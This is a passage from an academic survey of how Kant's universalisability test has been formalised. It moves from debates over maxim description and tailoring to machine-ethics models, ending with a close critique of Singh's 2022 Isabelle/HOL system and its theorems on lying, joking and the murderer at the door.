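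Jens Timmermann (2018), in *A tale of two conflicts*, agrees that the words "at the same time" matter, but denies that they move the test outside the world in which the maxim is a universal law. He also suggests that something like Kleingeld's contradiction exists within the immoral agent's will. Kleingeld denies this in a reply, saying that the agent discovers the contradiction counterfactually, in moral reflection. A man who makes a false promise does not actually will that everyone do so, and he would contradict himself only if he willed this too. A formal version should therefore test whether W(M(a)) and W(U) can be true together, without assuming that W(U) is true of anyone.

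Kleingeld's reading does not make violence easier to classify. She grants that, on her reading too, convenience killing seems to produce a contradiction only in the second way, and she relies on the argument about latitude to condemn it.

### John Doe and the problem of tailoring

The mother's case showed that a verdict can change with the description of the maxim. Agents can exploit this by tailoring, which means adding irrelevant detail to a maxim until it passes. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". If this were a universal law, only people called John Doe would lie. There are so few of them that trust would survive and the lie would still work, so the maxim passes although it ought to be forbidden.

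The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought the problem fatal. In *Acting on Principle*, O'Neill quotes her charge that Kant's rule is "useless without stipulations" about which descriptions of an act are relevant.

O'Neill herself answers that not every true description of what someone does is a maxim. In a passage quoted in *Reading Onora O'Neill*, she applies the test to the underlying intention, which guides and controls the agent's more specific intentions. John Doe's underlying intention is to get easy money by lying, and his name does not guide anything he does. A formal language could include a relation for one intention governing another, and apply the test only to the intention that governs the others.

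In the same passage, however, O'Neill concludes that the test primarily distinguishes acts that have moral worth from acts that lack it, not right outward acts from wrong ones. If that is correct, an operator F based on the test would not mean "forbidden" in the sense usual in deontic logic.

Herman holds that people describe their situations using rules they have already learned, which she calls rules of moral salience. These rules pick out the features that call for moral attention. Another person's reliance on what John Doe tells her is such a feature, but his name is not. This blocks the tailored maxim, but people then need some moral knowledge before they apply the test. In a formal system, the user would have to supply a list of relevant circumstances or a rule for finding them, because the form of a sentence does not determine whether a circumstance is relevant. "My name is John Doe"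 and "I am short of money" fit equally well in the place for C. Singh accepts this as a limitation and leaves it to future work.

A poor description can also make an innocent maxim fail. Critics of Kant cite the maxim of marrying a man, in the circumstance "when I am a man", in order to spend one's life with him. If all men did this, they say, sexual reproduction would stop. According to Singh, Kantians often reply that the circumstance should be "when I love a man", and the maxim then passes. Korsgaard discusses the similar case of becoming a doctor in order to make a living, which not everyone could do. She recommends specifying the features of the profession that the agent wants, since these are closer to the reasons the maxim should contain.

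### Maxims as laws for one agent

Mandle's account suggests a way to tell which details belong to a maxim. He takes a maxim to be a causal law, like a law of nature except that it covers only the agent responsible for the act. Causal laws support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. A ship that the current carries downstream would still have gone that way if it had been painted red. Likewise, a merchant who charges a child a fair price would still have charged it if she had been taller or had come five minutes later. If he would have overcharged her had his reputation been safe, that is evidence that he was acting for the sake of his business.

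The same check applies to John Doe. If he would still have lied under another name, his name is not part of his maxim. The check would not rule out the maxim of a man who really would stop lying if he changed his name, perhaps because he thinks his current name is lucky. That maxim would still pass, unless Korsgaard's point about the six-pound baby applies and a name is not recognisable as a reason for lying.

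Mandle holds that a formal language should represent a maxim as a conditional about what the agent would do in other possible worlds. The material implication C → A is too weak, since it is true whenever C is false. The claim that C → A holds in every possible world is too strong, because it allows no exceptions, such as the ship not moving downstream if its anchor had been down. The language needs a counterfactual conditional, which can be true even if some further circumstance would make the agent act differently. Turning the maxim into a universal law then only requires removing the restriction to one agent.

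Mandle also stresses that nobody observes a maxim directly, even their own, and that Kant just stipulates the maxims in his examples. A formal system that takes a maxim as input likewise needs someone to stipulate it. The system can test a maxim attributed to the merchant, but it cannot establish that he acted on it.

### Individual maxims and their types

Kahn argues that the restriction to one agent should also apply to the verdict. If two people each adopt the maxim "I will make a lying promise in order to get a car", most Kantians, including Rawls, test the type they share and then apply the verdict to each person's token. Kahn would test each token directly and treat any verdict on the type as a generalisation from the verdicts on the tokens. He also rejects a third view, that we should first test lying promises in general, whatever their purpose.

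Kahn's first argument starts from the wording of the formula. Kant commands each agent to act on maxims that he or she can will as universal laws, whereas a command to conform to universal laws would presuppose laws that hold regardless of what the agent can will. What people can will depends partly on what they believe. Kahn cannot will to build a perpetual motion machine because he believes it is impossible, but the seventeenth-century writer John Wilkins could. Kahn's second argument is that the categorical imperative is a principle of autonomy, so an agent's obligations must come from that agent's own will.

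Kahn's perpetual motion example does not establish his point, because a person who cannot will a maxim at all does not adopt it, so there are no two tokens of the maxim with different verdicts. His example of suicide from self-love is better, because two people could both adopt that maxim, and only the one who believed that self-love has a natural purpose would be unable to universalise it. But the same reasoning seems to favour the misinformed. A borrower who believed that lenders would go on trusting everybody could will false promising as a universal law, and his false promise would then be permissible.

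Kahn's remaining argument appeals to the principle that "ought" implies "can". In his example, a woman sees a car bearing down on a child. She is generally able to rescue a child in this situation, but she is dehydrated and will get a cramp if she runs. Kahn holds that she has a duty to attempt the rescue but no duty to succeed, because her duty depends on what she can do on that occasion. He thinks this fits better with verdicts on individual tokens, though he does not claim that either view entails the other.

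To express Kahn's view, a formal language must assign deontic status to a maxim and an agent together, as in P(m, a), and perhaps to a time. It must also represent the agent's beliefs and abilities. The opposing view can use the same notation with the added axiom that, for any agents a and b, P(m, a) holds if and only if P(m, b) does. A language in which P applies only to m has this axiom built in, so it can neither state nor deny Kahn's view.

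## Formal models of Kantian ethics for machines, 2006 to 2023

A logic with formulas such as P(m) must represent the maxim m. Between 2006 and 2023 several researchers sketched or built formal versions of Kant's ideas, most of them so that machines could tell right from wrong. Kroy had left purposes out of his principle. We can test whether a later model includes them by changing the purpose while keeping the act and circumstances the same, and seeing whether the verdict can change.

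### Powers's three routes

*Deontological Machine Ethics* (Powers, 2005) suggests that a machine could classify prospective actions as forbidden, permissible or obligatory by testing the maxim of each for consistency. The verdict applies to the action rather than the maxim. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006) considers three views of how the test might work.

On the first view, mere consistency, the machine deduces actions directly from facts. Powers warns that such a test may be vacuous, because it might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. It would then miss the maxim of false promising, whose contradiction depends on facts about when lenders trust people. Powers therefore considers adding subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules, but the verdict then depends on which rules the programmer adds.

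The second view uses nonmonotonic logic, in which a new premise can remove an old conclusion. Suppose a machine has the rule that lenders normally believe promises, and infers that a borrower's promise will get him the money. If we add the premise that everyone in need promises falsely, the machine withdraws that conclusion. Ordinary deductive logic cannot do this, because adding premises never removes a conclusion. Kant's test seems to need this kind of reasoning, because to apply it we must work out which everyday expectations would fail in the world of the universal law.

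On the third view, coherency, moral deliberation resembles belief revision, the theory of how to restore consistency when a new belief conflicts with old ones. The borrower would add the universal version of his maxim to everything he already accepts, find a conflict, and give something up. But there is usually more than one way to restore consistency. He could drop the maxim or his belief that lenders learn from being cheated, and Kant's verdict follows only if he must drop the maxim.

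Bentzen and Lindner observed in 2018 that Powers had given no details of a formalisation. The three sketches do not specify what a maxim contains, so it is undetermined whether a change of purpose could change the verdict. It could if the programmer wrote the purpose into the maxim.

### Reasons in place of purposes

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, do fix it. They hold that an action, unlike mere behaviour, rests on reasons, and they write it as a conditional that they call an action plan. Their example is a shopper, a, who sees watches in an open case:

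- C₁(a): a would like to have a new watch.
- C₂(a): a can get away with stealing one.
- A(a): a will now steal the watch.

The plan is C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ⇒ A(a). Unlike material implication, the double arrow means that a takes the conditions on the left as sufficient reason for the act on the right. Each condition must also be necessary, meaning that a would not be committed to stealing without it.

The generalisation principle requires that a can rationally believe that these reasons are consistent with everyone who has the same reasons acting in the same way. Let ◇S mean that a can rationally believe S, let Phys(S) mean that S is physically possible, and let C(a) be the conjunction of all the reasons. The plan is generalisable only if

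◇Phys(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x))).

If every shopper with these reasons stole a watch, shops would put the watches under glass and install security systems. Then *a* could no longer get away with the theft, so C₂(*a*) would be false. Since *a* cannot rationally believe that the three parts of the formula could all be true together, the plan is unethical. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) changed "only if" to "if and only if", which made passing the test sufficient as well as necessary for a plan to be generalisable.

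"Physically possible" is too weak a condition for the test, because a world in which every shopper steals and no shopkeeper reacts breaks no law of physics. To reach the intended verdict, we have to count as possible only worlds in which people respond as we would expect. Kim and colleagues in effect accept this, since they treat the result as an empirical question, to be answered for instance by asking shop owners what they would do if theft were widespread. Their other example is a self-driving ambulance that uses its siren whenever this would shorten the trip. The plan fails if most drivers would come to ignore sirens under such a policy. The agent here is the software's designer, whose plan the ambulance carries out.

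An action plan has no separate place for the purpose, so the thief's wish for a watch is one of the reasons. But the double arrow marks which conditions the agent acts on, which the condition in O{A|B} could not do, and so a change of purpose can change the verdict. If the man who tells a rich friend that he has inherited a castle is a swindler, his reasons include that he wants a loan and that the story will get him one. The second reason would be false if everyone in his position told such stories. If he is joking, his reasons are that he wants to amuse her and that the story will do so, and both could still be true if everyone told such stories. The joker may also be short of money and glad of a loan, but neither fact is part of his plan.

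This works only if the reasons include the belief that the act will succeed. If the borrower listed only "I need money" as his reason for a false promise, his plan would pass, since he could still need money and say the words in a world where nobody believed them. Hooker and Kim's requirement that the reasons be sufficient rules this list out, because the borrower would not promise if promising got him nothing. Once he adds "a false promise will get me money", the plan fails for much the same reason as on Korsgaard's practical reading.

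Hooker and Kim also address tailoring. In their example, an ambulance driver with no emergency turns on the siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss. Stated this narrowly, his plan would pass, because so few drivers are late for their bosses in heavy traffic. But if he would also use the siren when late to collect his children, his real reason is that it is important to be on time, and a plan based on that reason fails. Hooker and Kim therefore require an action plan to be as general as possible while still describing the agent's reasoning. Formally, if C ⇒ A is an action plan and C′ is strictly stronger than C, then C′ ⇒ A is not an action plan. For John Doe, this rule gives the same result as Mandle's counterfactual check. The rule alone is not enough to determine which of two candidate plans is the real one, and Hooker and Kim leave that to people.

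Violence falls under a separate principle of respect for autonomy, which forbids plans that interfere with the ethical plans of others. Murder interferes with nearly all of the victim's plans, so the mother who kills in order to sleep violates this principle whether or not her maxim could be a universal law. The same outward act can violate the principle in one case and not in another. If b plans to cross the street only when no cars are coming, pulling b back from an empty street interferes with that plan, but pulling b out of the path of an unseen car does not. These cases differ in their circumstances, so they do not show that purpose matters.

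Kim and colleagues say that they evaluate the action plan because the agent's reasons are essential to moral assessment. An action plan is close to a maxim, and their test universalises it. But their notation contains no obligation operator. The symbol ◇ concerns what an agent can rationally believe, and they use English to state the conclusion that a plan is unethical. They add that their principles differ from Kant's own formulas, and that they only borrow logical notation, without defining a deductive system or a formal semantics. Nobody can therefore prove within their system, for example, that a plan is permissible whenever its omission is not obligatory.

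### Goals in a causal model

Bentzen and Lindner do supply a formal semantics, for Kant's rule that one must never treat a person merely as a means. Their model is a tuple (A, B, C, F, G, P, K, W), in which the letters are not deontic operators:

- A, B and C contain the actions, the background conditions and the possible consequences, each of which is true or false.
- F contains equations that determine whether each consequence occurs.
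- G gives each action its own set of goals.
- P contains the persons who count morally, including the agent.
- K records which actions and consequences affect which persons, and whether for better or worse.
- W contains the situations, each of which specifies the action performed and the background conditions.

One event causes another if both occur and the second would not have occurred without the first. An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively. It treats a person as a means if it, or something it causes, both affects that person and causes one of its goals. An action is permissible if and only if it treats as an end everyone it treats as a means.

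In one of Bentzen and Lindner's examples, Bob gives Alice flowers so that Celia will be happy when she sees how pleased Alice is. Bob's only goal is Celia's happiness. Alice's happiness affects Alice and causes that goal, so Bob treats her as a means. Celia's happiness does not affect Alice, so he does not treat Alice as an end, and the action is forbidden even though it benefits everyone. When Bentzen and Lindner add Alice's happiness to Bob's goals and change nothing else, he treats her as an end too, and the action becomes permissible.

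Unlike von Wright's operators, the model also separates the swindler from the joker, even if the joker gets a loan that he was not after. Suppose that telling the story about the castle both amuses the friend and brings about a loan that harms her. If the goal is the loan, it affects her negatively and telling the story is forbidden. If the goal is her amusement, it affects her positively, and the loan does not count because it does not cause the amusement, so telling the story is permissible.

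Bentzen and Lindner also offer a stricter reading, on which an action treats a person as a means whenever one of its direct consequences affects that person, even as a side effect. Someone who diverts a runaway tram from five people towards one treats the one as a means only on the stricter reading. On both readings, the goals determine whom an action treats as an end, so purpose can affect the verdict.

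The model may make permissibility depend too much on purpose. When Kant's shopkeeper charges a child the fair price, he benefits the child as a means of protecting his own reputation, which is his only goal. This case has the same structure as the flowers example, with the child in Alice's place and the shopkeeper in Celia's. The model therefore forbids him to charge the fair price from that motive, although Kant counts doing so as conforming with duty. Bentzen and Lindner accept a similar consequence for taxi passengers, whose goals must include the driver earning money.

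The verdict also depends on how the modeller describes the purpose. In another example, Bob wants to kill himself to escape pain. Bentzen and Lindner enter death as his goal and argue that it cannot benefit him, since he would no longer exist. The model therefore forbids the suicide. If we entered relief from pain as the goal and recorded it as good for him, the model would permit the suicide. The definitions do not settle which entry is correct, although this is where a Kantian and a critic would disagree.

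The model evaluates actions, and each action has exactly one set of goals. To compare two purposes for the same act, one must build two models, as Bentzen and Lindner do in their flowers example, or list the act twice under different names. The language has no expression for an act together with its purpose. The model also contains no world of the universal law, because the formula it represents does not require one.

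### Rules without truth values

The models so far use sentences that are true or false to describe what agents do. A maxim, like a command, is neither true nor false. *Formalizing Kant's Rules*, by Evans, Sergot and Stephenson, offers a logic for rules of this sort, although its subject is Kant's theory of knowledge. They interpret the judgement "all humans are mortal" as a rule for thinking: if you count something as human, also count it as mortal. The parts of the rule are mental acts, which have no truth values.

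Their simplest system has two kinds of rule, commands ("if you are doing p, do q") and permissions ("if you are doing p, feel free to do q"). From a set of rules and the acts already under way, the logic computes every acceptable combination of acts. If the rules are "feel free to do p", "feel free to do q" and "never do both", the acceptable outcomes are doing neither, doing only p and doing only q. In their example from perception, someone who sees yellow and black stripes and hears a buzzing may perceive a bee or a wasp, but must not count the same thing as both.

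This style of logic could help with maxims in two ways. First, a maxim could enter the logic as a rule, without first becoming a proposition. Second, permission has its own kind of rule, so "may" does not have to be defined as "not obligatory not to", and a prohibition is a command that leaves no acceptable way to comply once the forbidden act is under way. Treating permission and prohibition this way would ease the earlier difficulty that nobody knows what the negation of a maxim is. The logic can also classify rules as inconsistent without treating any of them as false. For example, the commands "do p" and "never do p" together leave no acceptable outcome.

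A moral version would still need much more. The rules do not include a purpose, so changing only the purpose cannot change what they allow. Their conditions are other acts, whereas the borrower's condition is that he needs money. The logic also derives which acts are allowed from given rules, while Kant's formula tests whether one may adopt a rule. Evans and colleagues suggest that their analysis might extend to moral rules, but leave this to future work.

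### Diekmann's maxims as judgements of results

Diekmann (2023) does test maxims directly in *Einführung in Mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie*. This German-language introduction to mathematical modelling in Isabelle/HOL, a proof checker, uses Kant's imperative as its main example. Diekmann says his interpretation is personal and partly contradicts Kant. He represents an act as a pair of worlds, one before the act and one after, so that only its measurable results count.

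A maxim in this model has the type

person ⇒ act ⇒ bool,

where "bool" means true or false. It is a function that takes a person and an act and returns whether the act is acceptable from that person's point of view. An example is the maxim that one should not lose property, which approves an act for Bob if he owns at least as much after it as before.

Diekmann also defines an intention as a function from a person and a world to the world that results when that person acts. The function may return nothing, which represents a failed attempt. This lets him distinguish a thief who finds nobody to rob from a person who does nothing, although neither changes the world. But the maxim takes only the resulting pair of worlds as input.

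Let i be an intention, w the given world, and do(p, i) the act that results when p carries out i in w. A maxim m satisfies Diekmann's imperative in w if and only if the following holds for every admissible i:

If some person p can carry out i and m(p, do(p, i)) is true, then m(q, do(r, i)) is true for all persons q and r.

The imperative requires that if an act conforms to the maxim for one person who performs it, it must conform from everyone's point of view, whoever performs it. Suppose Bob owns 4 units, everyone else owns nothing, and the intention is to set one's own property to 3. Alice gains by doing this, so the act conforms to the maxim of not losing property for her. Bob would lose a unit, so it does not conform for him. The maxim therefore fails the imperative in this world.

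The structure of Diekmann's model resembles Kroy's principle, which moves from "permissible for someone" to "permissible for everyone", and it has the same weakness. Maxims that approve everything and maxims that approve nothing both pass. Diekmann writes that he lacks non-trivial examples of maxims that pass for all intentions. He also treats Kant's imperative as a generalisation of the Golden Rule, while acknowledging that the two are fundamentally different. Olson's complaint about Kroy and the Golden Rule fits Diekmann's model better than Kroy's, because Diekmann's test is whether an act is acceptable to the people it affects.

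The admissible intentions are those that do not pick out anyone by name. Diekmann checks this by swapping two people together with all their properties in the world, letting the second act in place of the first, and swapping them back. The result must be the same as without the swap. An intention of the form "if I am Alice, do one thing, otherwise another" fails the check. The check excludes only direct reference to a person, so it does not solve the John Doe problem if having a certain name is one of the properties in the world. The name then moves with the swap, and the intention to lie "when my name is John Doe" is admissible. Diekmann notes that the intention to take property from everyone richer than oneself also passes.

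Purpose cannot change the verdict in this model. If the swindler and the joker bring about the same change in the world, they perform the same act, so any given maxim yields the same verdict for both. The definitions allow worlds of any type, so they could include people's purposes, but this would give up Diekmann's restriction to measurable results. He says that reducing acts to their results probably conflicts strongly with Kant's view, but that judging intentions without their consequences is too abstract for him.

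### Which models evaluate maxims

| Model | What receives the verdict | Place of the purpose | Can purpose alone change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | An action, by way of its maxim | Not specified | Undetermined |
| Hooker and Kim; Kim and colleagues | An action plan | Among the agent's reasons | Yes, if it changes the reasons |
| Bentzen and Lindner | An action in a given model | A set of goals for each action | Yes |
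| Evans and colleagues | Combinations of mental acts | None | No |
| Diekmann | A function that judges results | None | No |

Diekmann applies the verdict to what he calls maxims, but this is not enough, because his maxims contain no circumstances, act or purpose. They are standards by which people judge acts, whereas Kant's borrower acts on his maxim. Bentzen and Lindner let purposes affect the verdict, but they apply it to the action.

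Hooker and Kim met Singh's demand in 2018 if it is only that the test should evaluate the principle on which someone acts, and that the purpose should be able to affect the result. They also universalised the principle, as Kant's formula requires. No model before 2022 met the demand if the maxim must also be the input to an obligation operator with defined rules. Hooker and Kim had no such operator, and without a semantics for the double arrow they could not have said when two action plans count as the same maxim.

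## Singh's 2022 system: a maxim as circumstances, act and goal

Unlike Hooker and Kim, Lavanya Singh started from a logic that already had an obligation operator, and she added Kant's formula to it as an axiom. She built the system for her bachelor's thesis at Harvard, *Automated Kantian Ethics*, in May 2022, and described it two months later in a conference article with the same title.

Singh required that a faithful formalisation make the maxim "the input to the obligation operator". She says neither of the two systems she compares with her own does this. One is Carmo and Jones's dyadic deontic logic (DDL) with nothing added, which serves as a control. The other is her reconstruction of Kroy's principle that an act permissible for someone is permissible for everyone.

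### The logic of Carmo and Jones

The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed DDL for duties that arise when somebody neglects another duty, such as the duty of Chisholm's Jones not to announce a visit he will not make. Hansson interpreted O{A|B}, "A is obligatory given B", by ranking worlds from better to worse. Carmo and Jones instead use a function, ob, which takes a set of worlds X as the context and returns the set of all propositions that are obligatory in that context. O{A|B} is true if and only if the set of A-worlds belongs to ob(X), where X is the set of B-worlds.

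Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, in *A Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, list five conditions on ob, which hold for any sets of worlds X, Y and Z:

1. ∅ ∉ ob(X). A contradiction is never obligatory.
2. If Y ∩ X = Z ∩ X, then Y ∈ ob(X) if and only if Z ∈ ob(X). Propositions that agree within the context have the same status there.
3. If every member of a non-empty collection of propositions is in ob(X), and all of them hold together at some world in X, then their intersection is in ob(X). Obligations combine if one can fulfil them together.
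4. If Y ⊆ X, Y ∈ ob(X) and X ⊆ Z, then (Z \ X) ∪ Y ∈ ob(Z). A duty in a narrow context becomes, in a wider one, the duty either to stay outside the narrow context or to do what it requires.
5. If Y ⊆ X, Z ∈ ob(X) and Y ∩ Z ≠ ∅, then Z ∈ ob(Y). A duty carries over to any narrower context in which one can still fulfil it.

Chisholm's four statements are consistent in this logic. Nitpick, a program that searches for models and counterexamples, found a two-world model of them. At world i₁ Jones goes to help his neighbours and tells them he is coming. At i₂, the actual world, he does neither. Since {i₁} is in ob({i₁, i₂}), he ought to go. Since {i₁} is in ob({i₁}), he ought to tell them given that he goes, and since {i₂} is in ob({i₂}), he ought not to tell them given that he stays at home. The duty to go does not hold in the context {i₂}, because he does not go at any world in it.

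Powers thought that a Kantian machine might need a nonmonotonic logic, in which new premises can remove old conclusions. Singh answers that DDL meets this need because it lets obligations lapse as the context changes. But they lapse only in special cases. If there is an unconditional duty not to lie, adding a murderer at the door to the context does not create an exception, because by condition 5 the duty still holds as long as one can refrain from lying. DDL also cannot withdraw an expectation, such as the expectation that lenders will believe promises, so Singh has to enter the loss of trust as a premise.

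### The operator and the maxim in Isabelle

Singh works in Isabelle/HOL, the proof checker that Diekmann also used. It is based on higher-order logic, where every expression has a type and functions can take other functions as arguments. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018), in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, translated DDL into this logic. They use a type i for worlds and the type bool for the values true and false. A proposition takes a world and returns true or false, so it has the type

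σ = i ⇒ bool.

The obligation operator takes two propositions and returns a third. Its type and definition are

O : σ ⇒ σ ⇒ σ, with O{B|A} ≡ λw. ob(A)(B).

Here λw introduces a function of the world w. Since w does not occur after the dot, an obligation that holds at one world holds at all of them.

Benzmüller and colleagues proved that a formula is valid in DDL exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic, given axioms that express the conditions on DDL models. They call the embedding "faithful" in this sense. Singh uses "faithful" to mean agreement with the literature on Kant, which no theorem of this kind could establish.

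Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2026), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, adapted the embedding to Gewirth's ethical theory. They note in their code that the embedding identifies a proposition with the set of worlds at which it is true. The operator O in Isabelle therefore gives equivalent propositions the same status, a limitation it shares with the operator in standard deontic logic.

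To represent maxims, Singh adds a type s for persons. She writes t for the type of propositions, and os for the type of open sentences, which are functions from persons to propositions. "Runs" is an open sentence, and applying it to Sara gives the proposition that Sara runs. A maxim is a triple (C, A, G) of type

(t, os, t).

The circumstances and the goal are propositions, since each is true or false at a world. In the false-promise example, "I am strapped for cash" is true at the actual world, and "I get some easy money" is still false. The act is an open sentence because its agent is whoever adopts the maxim.

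The operator O takes only propositions, so it cannot take a maxim, which is a triple. Singh's version of Kant's formula uses a predicate, *prohibited*, which takes a maxim and a person and returns a proposition. The article does not print the definition of *prohibited* or *permissible*, but any definition that uses O must first build a proposition from the maxim.

Someone also has to write the maxim in this notation. Singh imagines an "ethics engine" that would do this automatically, for instance by turning a military drone's choice of whether to bomb a factory beside a hospital into a triple. The engine would then apply the Kantian test, the only part Singh built, to the triple and convert the verdict into an instruction.

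### The definitions and the false promise

The article defines its terms as follows, for a maxim M = (C, A, G) and a person s.

| Term | Definition | Meaning according to Singh |
|---|---|---|
| Willing | will M s ≡ ∀w (C → A(s)) w | At every world where the circumstances hold, s does A |
| Effective | effective M s ≡ ∀w (will M s ↔ G) w | If s wills M, the goal is achieved, and if not, it is not |
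| Not universalisable | not_universalizable M s ≡ ∀w (∀p will M p) → ¬effective M s | If everyone wills M, it is not effective |
| Well-formed | well_formed M s ≡ ∀w (¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s))) w | The circumstances do not contain the act or the goal |
| FUL | ∀M, s (∀w well_formed M s w) → (not_universalizable M s → ∀w prohibited M s w) | A well-formed maxim that is not universalisable is prohibited |

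Singh explains that willing a maxim means adopting it as a principle to live by. The definition expresses this as a pattern of conduct across worlds. It uses material implication, so a person also trivially counts as willing the maxim if the circumstances never arise. The goal enters the test through the definition of effectiveness rather than the definition of willing. The definition of effectiveness is meant to capture Korsgaard's practical reading, and it is demanding because it requires that the goal is never achieved in any other way.

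Olson's *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* describes Singh's system as the work most closely related to its own, but claims to better represent how effectiveness derives from principles of the will.

To apply these definitions to the false promise, let C be "Ann is short of cash", let A(x) be "x falsely promises to repay a loan", and let G be "Ann gets some easy money".

1. If Ann wills the maxim, she makes a false promise at every world where she is short of cash.
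2. Suppose that everyone wills it. Then everyone makes false promises at every world where C holds.
3. Add the premise that lenders in such a world do not believe promises, and suppose that C holds. Then Ann wills the maxim but does not get the money, so the two sides of the biconditional in the definition of effectiveness have different truth values.
4. The maxim is therefore not effective for Ann when everyone wills it, which means that it is not universalisable.
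5. Being short of cash does not include promising anything or getting money, so the maxim is well-formed according to Singh's explanation of the term. By the FUL axiom, it is prohibited for Ann.

The premise in step 3 plays the same role as Kant's claim that lenders would laugh at the promise. It does not follow from the definitions, and without it a user would have no reason to think that the promise fails.

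Only the act in this maxim takes a person as an argument. The circumstances and the goal still refer to Ann when the maxim is universalised, so in step 2 everyone makes false promises whenever Ann is short of cash, rather than when they themselves are. Giving C and G the type os as well would fix this, because both could then vary from person to person.

The article's printed definition of willing also differs slightly from the usage in its proofs. In the definition, the quantifier over worlds comes first, so a person wills a maxim either at every world or at none. The Isabelle proofs apply W m p ("p wills m") to a world, so whether p wills m can vary from one world to another.

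### Well-formed maxims and the checks with Nitpick

The Kantian literature does not discuss well-formedness. Singh introduced it after finding that the axiom is inconsistent if it also applies to badly formed maxims. Her example of such a maxim is "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Here C, A(s) and G are the same proposition, so C → G and C → A(s) are true at every world and the definition excludes the maxim.

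Singh regards this as a philosophical discovery that she made thanks to the computer. She argues that a maxim of the form "I will do X when X for reason X" cannot guide anyone's action, so it is the wrong kind of thing for Kant's formula to evaluate. Her argument against such maxims is plausible, but the inconsistency alone shows only that the axiom needs some restriction, not that it needs this one. Moreover, ¬(C → G) is true at a world only if C is true and G is false there. This is a much stronger requirement than that the circumstances not contain the goal, and it affects every verdict in the system.

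The formalisation adds about 100 lines of code to the embedding of DDL. Singh first stated the FUL as a conjecture in DDL, and Nitpick found a counterexample with one person and one world, where the circumstances hold, the person does not perform the act, and the goal is not achieved. The FUL therefore does not follow from DDL, and adding it makes the logic stronger. Singh then added it as an axiom, and Nitpick found a model with one world and two people in which all the axioms hold, so the axioms are consistent.

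The second check matters because every statement follows from inconsistent axioms in classical logic. Benzmüller and Parent (2018), in *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning*, illustrated this with an example from European data protection law. A firm ought to process personal data lawfully. If it does, it ought to keep the data, and if it does not, it ought to erase them. The firm has processed some data unlawfully. In standard deontic logic these statements are inconsistent, and the theorem provers derived a duty to erase the data, a duty not to erase them, and a duty to kill the boss. When they switched to DDL for the same statements, Nitpick found a model, and the provers still derived the duty to erase the data but not the duty to kill the boss.

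Singh's check covers only the axioms. Her theorems about lying and joking add assumptions, and the article reports no model in which these also hold. If a theorem's assumptions contradicted the axioms or one another, Isabelle could prove any conclusion from them.

### Lies and jokes

Singh answers the objection that Kant's ban on lying extends to jokes with two theorems, one stating that lying is prohibited and the other that joking is permissible. The theorem about lying has five assumptions:

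1. The maxim m consists of circumstances c, an act a and a goal g.
2. It is well-formed at every world, for every person.
3. It is a lie, which means that the act requires knowingly uttering a falsehood and the goal requires that someone believe this falsehood.
4. If everyone utters a certain statement as a falsehood at a world, nobody believes the statement there. Singh calls this the convention of trust.
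5. The circumstances hold at every world.

The intended argument starts from the supposition that everyone wills the maxim. The circumstances hold by the fifth assumption, so everyone utters the falsehood. Nobody then believes it, by the convention of trust, and the goal fails because it requires that somebody believe it. The maxim is therefore not universalisable, and the FUL axiom prohibits it. The fifth assumption is necessary because, at a world where the circumstances did not hold, everyone would count as willing the maxim without lying.

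Singh considers the convention of trust so widely accepted that most philosophers do not justify it. Her formal version is narrower than the ordinary idea because it concerns a world where everyone utters the same statement. When Ann and Ben each say "I will repay you", they make two different statements, one about Ann and one about Ben. To cover false promises as Kant describes them, the convention would have to apply to a kind of statement.

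For the theorem about joking, Singh changes only the third assumption. The act still requires knowingly uttering a falsehood, but the goal no longer requires that anyone believe it. This follows Korsgaard's view of jokes. Singh calls both definitions thin, since the definition of lying leaves out the intention to deceive and the definition of joking leaves out humour.

These definitions distinguish the swindler from the joker in the example of the inherited castle, because the friend must believe the story to lend money but not to be amused. Singh attributes her two results to the system's "robust conception of a maxim".

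One advantage that Singh claims for Isabelle is that it can list the facts used in a proof, so that people can see why the system reached a verdict. The list for the theorem about lying is surprising. The proof has three steps:

- If everyone wills m at every world, then the goal fails wherever the circumstances hold. For this step Isabelle uses the first, second and fifth assumptions.
- The maxim is not universalisable. This step uses the first and second assumptions.
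- The maxim is prohibited. This step uses the second assumption and the FUL axiom.

The proof uses neither the definition of a lie nor the convention of trust. Its first step should use them, because they are supposed to explain why the goal fails. The prohibition must therefore come from somewhere else in the definitions.

The proof about joking uses the first three assumptions, including the definition of a joke, but not the convention of trust. This makes sense, since someone who wants to amuse does not need to be believed. But the goal could still fail in other ways. For example, a joke that everyone told might stop being funny. To support the permission, the theorem needs a further premise that people would still be amused. Without it, the theorem does not show that the maxim is still effective when everyone wills it.

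### The murderer at the door

Singh's third theorem concerns a harder case. A murderer called Bill knocks at the door and asks where Sara is. She is in the house, and the person who answers the door could protect her by saying that she is away. Critics argue that Kant's formula forbids this lie because, if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing the answers and would search the house anyway.

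Singh follows Korsgaard's reply in "The Right to Lie" (1986). Bill cannot announce that he has come to commit murder, so he has to assume that the householder does not know who he is. The householder's maxim is therefore to lie to a liar. Even if everyone acted on this maxim, Bill would believe the answer, because he would think that he had not been recognised. Korsgaard limits the argument to murderers who conceal their purpose. She holds that if a murderer announced it, the right response would be to refuse to answer.

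The theorem has six assumptions:

1. The murderer's maxim is well-formed.
2. The householder's maxim is well-formed.
3. If the victim is protected, then the murderer believes that she is not at home.
4. If one person believes that another is uttering a sentence as a falsehood, the first person does not believe the sentence. Singh calls this the convention of belief.
5. Suppose that a maxim is universalised, and that one person believes that another takes its circumstances to hold. Then the first person believes that the other performs the act. Singh calls this the universalisability assumption.
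6. The murderer is at the door at every world.

The third assumption reverses the conditional in Singh's explanation, which is that Bill will not search the house if he thinks Sara is away. Singh says the fourth is nearly true by definition. The fifth is the strongest of her common-sense assumptions and represents the idea that if everyone acts in a certain way, people notice.

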